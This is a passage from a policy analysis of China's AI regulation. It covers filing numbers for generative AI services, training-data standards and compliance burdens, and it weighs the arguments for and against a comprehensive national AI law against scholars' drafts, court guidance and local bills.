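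Companies must also screen training data. If more than 5 percent of the material from a source is illegal or harmful, they may not use that source. This limit comes from a technical document that a national standards committee issued in February 2024. Kawashima treats the document as the working guide to the Interim Measures. A national standard followed in 2025. According to Pi and colleagues, it requires checks throughout a model's life, including audits of training data and monitoring after launch, and is now the benchmark for the generative AI filing.

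Officials can therefore change the tests by rewriting a standard, without amending the rule. Sheehan says that companies and researchers help shape these standards, so the standards are the part of the system closest to what Xue recommends. One drawback is that outsiders can see that a standard has changed but not whether poor results from the earlier tests were the reason.

### What the filing numbers show

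The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reports generative AI filings every few months. The table combines its figure for 2024, which Kawashima cites, with later announcements. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) covers 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) covers January and February 2026, and a second Digital Policy Alert entry covers March and April. The business news outlet Yicai carried the next two notices in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The CAC published the latest figures on 20 November in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

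| Period | New services filed | Total services filed | Total apps registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| To end of 2024 | | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 796 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 868 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 1,245 | 955 |

The app total for 2024 and both totals for April 2026 are sums from the published figures.

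The algorithm registry is much larger. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 3,234 filings for deep synthesis algorithms alone in April 2025. By November 2025, Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithms of all types, almost 88 percent of them generative, from 3,787 organisations. A chatbot can appear in both systems, so adding their totals would count some chatbots twice.

The last column of the table contains the best evidence that officials adjusted the system. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed does not need the full procedure. Its owner registers it with the local CAC office, and Pi and colleagues say officials do not examine its substance first. In September and October 2026, 224 apps were registered this way, while 133 services completed the full procedure. In mid-2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC could not keep up with the filings and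 was thinking of sorting them by risk. That August the agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, used the words "agile governance" and promised to simplify the process and cut companies' costs. The backlog may have led officials to ease the procedure for simpler cases, but this is not stated in any public document.

Zhuang's remark also shows that the agency that drafted the three rules was using the term "agile governance" by 2024, a year after the last of them took effect.

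Filing totals are a poor measure of innovation or strictness. The CAC publishes successful filings but not failed ones, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate. Local governments also pay companies to file. Qian reports in *China's AI Landscape* that Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025, and that many cities count local filings as a sign of success.

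Qian also found that the public records almost never show new versions of a model. Companies are supposed to report changes, but DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, and the CAC's notice for September and October 2026 lists only one amended filing. Officials may follow new versions privately, and Bit Wise heard that they stay in touch with companies after launch. But to learn from a fast-moving technology, regulators need to know when it changes, and the public registry contains little evidence that they record those changes.

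### Old tools in newer rules

Chinese regulators built on their earlier work when they developed the labelling rules. They introduced a rough duty in 2019 and a detailed one in the deep synthesis rules. In September 2024 the CAC published draft labelling measures and a draft mandatory standard on how to apply the labels, and it finalised the measures in 2025. By then companies had been labelling AI-generated media under the deep synthesis rules for about two years. Refining a duty after a period of use follows the agile governance approach, though the drafts alone cannot show which practical problems the CAC was trying to fix.

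The rules on AI companions (chatbots that imitate a human personality) reuse more of these tools. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, report in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a companion service must undergo a security assessment once it reaches certain thresholds, such as one million registered users. App stores must check that a service complies before they list it, as they already did under the deep synthesis rules. The user threshold improves on the older test of whether a service could influence public opinion, because a company can tell whether it has reached the threshold. One of the 133 new filings in the CAC's November 2026 notice is for a human-like service.

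The purpose of the rules has also widened. Sheehan says the first ones mainly protected censorship, while those of the past two years also address psychological harm to users and job losses. The state sometimes acts harshly from the start in these newer areas. Yin and colleagues note that the founder of Alien Chat, a companion service, faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content that its AI generated.

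### What compliance costs, and what officials learned

When regulators reuse existing tools, companies' duties accumulate. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a company whose product has a chatbot, a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm needs a generative AI filing for the chatbot and an algorithm filing for each of the other two. According to Bit Wise, the chatbot usually needs an algorithm filing as well, bringing the total to four filings. Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice in the algorithm registry alone, once for its consumer app and once for its business customers.

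According to Qian, the review takes two to five months for a new model and two to three months for a service that deploys an existing one. Sheehan reports that some companies looked at the requirements, gave up on generative AI, and turned to industrial uses of the technology instead. Yin and colleagues add that officials are more cautious about products that depend on foreign software or servers.

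The lawyers told Bit Wise that the procedure kept changing, so one company's experience was a poor guide for the next, even a few months later. A regulator can regard that as flexibility, but the uncertainty is itself a burden on a company trying to plan a launch.

When the CAC first met companies about their algorithms in 2022, Sheehan writes, its staff had "only a crude understanding of the technology". They learned a great deal over years of designing tests and going through the results with companies, and he thinks enforcement has become "far more streamlined and reasonable". His account is the strongest testimony that regulating early helped, because officials who had waited for a complete law would have missed that practice.

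It is still one expert's judgment, and the available figures only partly support it. The CAC completed 497 generative AI filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, but a rise in applications could explain the increase as easily as faster reviews could. No comparable figures show whether the average wait has fallen since 2023.

### Regulation and China's progress in AI

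In his June 2026 essay, Sheehan responds to American opponents of AI regulation who warn that it would let China take the lead. He argues that China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and largely caught up with the United States in that time. When the Interim Measures took effect in 2023, China's best models were far behind and the gap seemed likely to grow. By early 2025, DeepSeek's V3 was good enough to cause American technology shares to lose hundreds of billions of dollars in value.

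That is good evidence against the claim that strict rules must cripple an AI industry, but it does not show that the rules helped. Sheehan says they did not cause the catch-up and gives more weight to researchers, capital and computing power. China trains more leading AI researchers than any other country, and companies such as Alibaba can build on a large scale. The same factors explain why American companies, with far more money and computing power, have regained some of their advantage over the past year.

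Sheehan gives the method some credit, arguing that narrow, flexible rules let companies keep innovating. Testing this would require knowing how Chinese companies would have done with no rules or under a single strict law, and they may have caught up despite months of delay. The rules also did not apply to much of the important work, because the Interim Measures exempt research that does not reach the public. DeepSeek is a weak test for the same reason. It was in the algorithm registry by June 2024, months before it released the models that made it famous, and the public record does not show whether officials tested those models before their release.

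## Whether China should replace separate rules with a comprehensive AI law

The Chinese government announced a draft of a single AI law in June 2023, a month before regulators adopted the Interim Measures on generative AI. It has since described the project in several ways but has not published a text.

### What the government has promised

The State Council and the legislature's standing committee each publish a yearly plan of the laws they intend to work on. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes both plans for 2026. IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) report two later statements by the state planning commission.

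| Date | Who | Wording | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | State Council | Prepare to submit a draft AI law to the legislature | A named bill, no deadline |
| May 2024 | State Council | The same | The same |
| May 2025 | State Council | Advance legislative work for the "healthy development" of AI | Work on the subject, no named bill |
| 11 May 2026 | State Council | Accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for AI's healthy development | Faster work on a broad text of unstated rank |
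| 11 May 2026 | Standing committee | "Relevant parties" research and draft; review as circumstances allow | No promise to review a bill in 2026 |
| 31 July 2026 | Planning commission | Speed up the "AI Law" | A named law again, no date |
| 3 November 2026 | Planning commission | Accelerate "foundational, comprehensive legislation" | A framework for other AI laws, no date |

The State Council softened its promise in 2025, referring to "legislative work" that could have ended in a law, a cabinet regulation or several smaller texts. In 2026 officials again aimed to cover AI as a whole, but the standing committee, which decides when to review a bill, has not committed to a particular course.

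There is little sign of a bill so far. The Justice Ministry, which vets the State Council's bills, had reviewed 37 legislative projects by mid-September. CCTV News's *今年以来司法部已审查完成37件立法项目* (2026) reports that a vice-minister named some of them, but not all, and an AI law was not among those he or she named. Caixin reported on 4 November that China still had no national AI statute. Two days later the standing committee ended its session by passing laws on cross-border corruption, Antarctica and other subjects. The only AI item from the session in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) was an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

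The November statement also suggests that officials intend to add a comprehensive law without replacing the narrow rules, and to keep writing more of them under it. The planning commission wants a foundational law alongside separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. The State Council's May plan has the same two parts.

### The case for waiting

Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that the right time for a national law depends on how well legislators understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how the present rules and regulators work. He says they cannot decide whom to regulate, or how strictly, without knowing those uses. Until then, he favors dealing with urgent problems first and letting courts, cities and pilot schemes try out solutions that a later law could adopt.

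Zhi also fears that a law covering every use of AI would contain little but empty principles. The English version, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), uses the phrase "excessive generality". A hospital's diagnostic system and a video app's ranking algorithm can do very different kinds of harm, and a clause that covers both may have to be vague. But narrow rules can also be vague, as the Interim Measures are on intellectual property.

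A bigger weakness is that there is no clear point at which Zhi's conditions would be met. AI will keep changing, so opponents of a law could argue every year that legislators don't yet understand AI well enough.

Yao Xu, who heads the secretariat of an AI governance centre at Fudan University, objects to the form of the law as well as its timing. In *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), an interview the university published in English, he says a comprehensive law is "by no means the best path". He shares Xue's worry that AI outpaces the law, and adds that people may need ten years to see what a new technology means. He prefers "moving fast in small steps" by quickly adjusting the existing rules, including the filing system. He thinks it is "worth discussing" whether that system needs reform now that nearly 800 models have gone through it.

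Yao cites Europe as a warning. Many countries copied the EU's data protection law, and by the time their own versions took effect, the EU had started to doubt parts of the original. He expects the EU's AI Act to be extremely hard to adjust as well. But an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to a July 2026 report in the National Law Review. The delay supports Yao's view that the EU set some duties too early, but it also shows that legislators can correct a large law before its hardest parts apply.

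Li Xueyao, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, proposes a third route in Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026). He would amend existing statutes on particular subjects, see how the changes work, and amend them again. This would give the new rules the rank of law without requiring a comprehensive AI law, though each amendment would still need the legislature's approval.

### The case for a law now

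Several scholars interviewed by Procuratorate Daily mention the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can easily control a new technology before they know what harm it will do, but by the time they know, controlling it has become difficult. Zhi and Yao emphasize how little governments know early on, while supporters of a comprehensive law emphasize how hard control becomes later. These supporters point to problems that regulators already understand but cannot solve with departmental rules.

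The clearest problem is copyright. China's Copyright Law has no provision on training AI models. Zeng Lin, a lawyer in Hangzhou, told Procuratorate Daily that courts can use the Interim Measures to explain what care a company should have taken. But because the Measures are only a departmental rule, Zeng said, courts cannot use them as the direct legal basis for deciding ownership or infringement. An illustrator who sues over training data therefore gets little help from China's main rule on generative AI. The CAC cannot fix this by revising the Measures, however quickly, because they would still be a departmental rule.

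In *AI立法地方探路* (2026), a report in the state news magazine Liaowang, officials and scholars who worked on local AI laws say that national legislation must also settle who is liable for injuries caused by AI. They want it to state first that an AI system has no legal personality, and then to divide responsibility among the company that provides a service, the organisation that deploys it and the person who uses it.

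Overlapping duties are a real problem but a weaker reason to pass a statute. Companies told the Zhejiang University scholars behind a new draft law that they faced duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms, according to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026). Small firms are hit harder because a large platform can spread the cost of its compliance staff over many products. But the CAC created the double filing and could merge the two procedures itself. A law would be more useful for giving the generative AI filing the explicit legal basis it lacks, or for abolishing that filing.

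Academic opinion has favoured legislation for some time. In *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a debate among Yang, Zhang and colleagues, the journal's editors called faster legislation the mainstream view among scholars but noted wide disagreement over the law's aims, structure and specific rules. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei's *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* (2024) lists five faults in China's existing approach: unclear aims, poor structure, uncertainty over who regulates, rigid methods and incomplete jurisdiction. The criticism of rigid methods contrasts with the view of the narrow rules' supporters, who praise their flexibility most. Xu and Zhang Limei recommend a statute with general principles followed by specific parts.

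Even Zhi accepts much of this. Over the next three to five years he wants clear rules on training data and liability, and he would eventually move algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment from departmental rules to a higher legal rank. He disagrees with supporters of a comprehensive law mostly about order, because he would fill the gaps through separate legislation first and combine the results later.

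### What the scholars' drafts propose

Scholars have drafted AI laws without waiting for the government. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, where Zhi also works, published a model law in August 2023, translated in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). In March 2024 Zhang Linghan, who defends the step-by-step rules, joined Yang Jianjun and other scholars in circulating a full draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. Four institutes at Zhejiang University released theirs on 24 September 2026. None of these texts has official standing, but they show what a law might change.

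**Filing or licensing.** The academy's group proposed a "negative list" of risky kinds of AI. A company would need a permit to develop or offer anything on the list, and would only have to file for everything else. These terms would be more accurate than the present ones, since a procedure now called filing can keep a chatbot off the market. Zhang and Yang would apply extra supervision to a category they call "critical AI", according to AGORA's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024).

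The Zhejiang group thinks fixed categories are not enough. Sun Xiaoxia, who presented its draft, told Red Star News, in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026), that danger comes from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliably it judges and what people ask it to do. The draft grades each separately:

- **Capability** has four levels, from assisting a person to acting autonomously.
- **Cognitive maturity** has four levels, which depend on accuracy, robustness, recognition of abnormal inputs, and whether a human can take over.
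- **The task** has three levels of impact. The draft presumes a high impact where life, liberty, jobs, education or public safety is at stake.

Sun gives the example of a system that can run continuously but cannot reliably recognise when something is abnormal. Whatever its category, it would be a bad match for a task that affects people's physical safety. A medical system might be suitable for sorting large numbers of scans but not for diagnosing rare diseases. Officials could then move it to easier work instead of banning it.

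This is the most agile of the three designs, because a company would repeat the assessment when the model, its use or its surroundings changed. It would also address a gap in the public registry, which rarely shows new versions of a model. But the grades allow 48 combinations, and Sun admits that the group still must work out how to test cognitive maturity and how large a difference counts as a mismatch. Repeated assessments could also bring back the paperwork that companies complained about.

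**Exemptions.** Zhang and Yang would let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases. A later academic proposal, described in MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules*, would clarify when training an open-source model is fair use and strengthen the "safe harbour" that protects generative AI providers from some infringement claims. Both proposals are more favourable to developers than the Interim Measures. The Zhejiang draft allows no exemption for the uses it prohibits outright, even for low-impact tasks.

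**Liability.** Zhang and Yang set out situations in which a developer, a provider or a user would be liable for misuse. The academy's group addressed the division of responsibility again in a revision that Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023) dates to 7 September 2023, weeks after the first version. The Zhejiang group would also apply its matching test to liability, but has not settled how a failed assessment would affect a claim under existing tort law. A legislature would have to decide whether passing the assessment protects a company whose system later injures someone.

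The Zhejiang group visited more than 20 companies and cut its text from 174 articles to 99 in five rounds of revision over about six months. This was quick, partly because a university can revise a proposal without needing ministries to agree.

### How courts, existing laws and cities fill the gaps

Courts cannot postpone a case until the legislature acts. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion of 24 articles on AI disputes. The Beijing News article *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026) presents the opinion as filling in for the missing law. The opinion's central principle is that liability should match a company's control over the risk and the care it could have taken. A provider cannot escape a copyright claim by saying that AI made the content. It does not have to predict and block every unlawful output, but it must take the necessary measures once a rights holder notifies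 it.

The court also gave developers some protection. Judges may find a developer not liable if it releases code modules free and open-source and publicly explains their functions and safety risks. Training a model on personal information that is already lawfully public will generally not count as infringement if the use is reasonable and the person has not expressly refused. The rules also help victims with evidence by letting judges accept their account of what a company's records contain if the company refuses without good reason to produce them. People whose faces appear in AI-made sexual fakes can ask for an order to stop the abuse before the case ends.

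Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua, explained the approach to liability in CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026). In general, liability requires fault. After an accident involving assisted driving, the driver, manufacturer and seller share liability according to their responsibility, or equally if a court cannot determine each one's share. Shen said the main dispute during drafting was whether rules would hold back the industry.

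The opinion answers more practical questions about liability than the three AI rules do, and judges can refine it case by case. But it guides courts on disputes after harm has occurred, and it cannot merge two filing procedures or create a new licence. As an opinion, it also ranks below a formal judicial interpretation. Five weeks after the court issued it, Procuratorate Daily reported that the copyright rules for training data still needed a revised Copyright Law, judicial interpretations and guiding cases.

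The legislature has also added AI provisions to older statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law, whose amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. The main AI provision in that law commits the state to supporting research, building computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring. It imposes no specific duties on AI companies and gives people no new claims against them, so Zhi is generous in saying that the new provisions provide a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI.

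A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which the standing committee first reviewed on 25 August 2026, goes much further. According to the People's Daily article *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026), a self-driving car would have to pass a test of whether it follows traffic rules before using the road, and its manufacturer or importer would be responsible for its traffic violations. The draft would also forbid platforms from using algorithms to force, encourage or tacitly allow workers to break traffic rules. A protection for delivery riders that began with a magazine article and a departmental rule may therefore become part of a national statute.

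Cities and provinces have been even more active. Shenzhen's regulation, *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022), took effect on 1 November 2022, and Shanghai passed one in the same year. Both require high-risk AI to be assessed before launch and rely mainly on disclosure and later checks for other AI. Liaowang reports that by October 2026, Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had bills in their legislatures, Guangzhou was preparing a third reading, and Guangdong and Hangzhou had consulted the public.

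Some of these bills include measures that national rules do not. Jiangsu's bill would let people demand an understandable explanation when an algorithm affects their rights in areas such as health care and finance. The Nanjing and Hangzhou bills would allow limited trials of products whose risks are uncertain. Hangzhou's draft also includes a liability exemption for open-source data and a flexible approach to the copyright limits on training, as the Hangzhou paper Daily Business reported in *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节* (2026).

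The Zhejiang scholars worked on their national proposal while researching two of Hangzhou's local bills, so local ideas are already reaching the national level. But most of the local texts are industry promotion laws written by governments that want to attract AI companies. A national legislature copying them would learn more about attracting investment than about compensating victims. A city also can't settle copyright or liability for the whole country.

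### Whether a comprehensive law could stay agile

A single law would end agile governance if it fixed details that officials can now change by revising a standard, such as the pass marks in the generative AI tests. The legislature would have to vote again whenever those numbers became outdated. The Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017 and was first amended eight years later. The legislature can make small corrections faster, and on 6 November 2026 it amended 15 laws in one decision, but it is unlikely to settle a dispute over who pays for AI's mistakes this way.

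Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, told Legal Daily that the law should concentrate on two frameworks. The first would name the values and interests that everyone working on AI must take seriously, and the second would establish who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. Ministries could then keep changing the technical rules within limits the legislature had set.

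The traffic bill already works this way. It makes manufacturers and importers responsible for a self-driving car's violations and leaves the police ministry to lead work on the detailed procedural rules. An AI law could similarly require a single filing procedure and state which services need it, while leaving the test questions to a standard. It could also authorise regulatory sandboxes, which Zhi supports.

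If the law contained only frameworks and delegated the rest, however, it would be the collection of empty principles that Zhi fears, and it would give the CAC a stronger legal basis for using the discretion it already has. The legislature would need to decide the questions that ministries cannot: when developers may train on copyrighted work, who is liable for harm, how large the penalties can be and how a company can challenge a refusal. Those answers need to be stable anyway, because companies and victims plan around them.

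On those terms, the case for passing a short law now is stronger than the case for waiting. China has had more than four years of experience with algorithm filing and three with generative AI services, and courts are already deciding the liability questions without a statute. The case for a long law that regulates every use of AI is much weaker, for the reasons Yao gives.

Zhi, Dai and Sun all want rules that adapt, but in their interviews none of them proposes a date by which officials must re-examine a rule and either renew it or let it lapse. Without such a date, flexibility depends on whether a regulator chooses to revise its own rules. Shenzhen offers a modest precedent. Liaowang reports that when the city's legislature checked how the city was applying its AI regulation, it found that officials were better at publishing lists of possible uses for AI than at putting those uses into practice.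 The city included the resulting recommendations in its later policies. A national law could require a similar check on the filing system every few years and require the results to be published, including how many applications failed and why.
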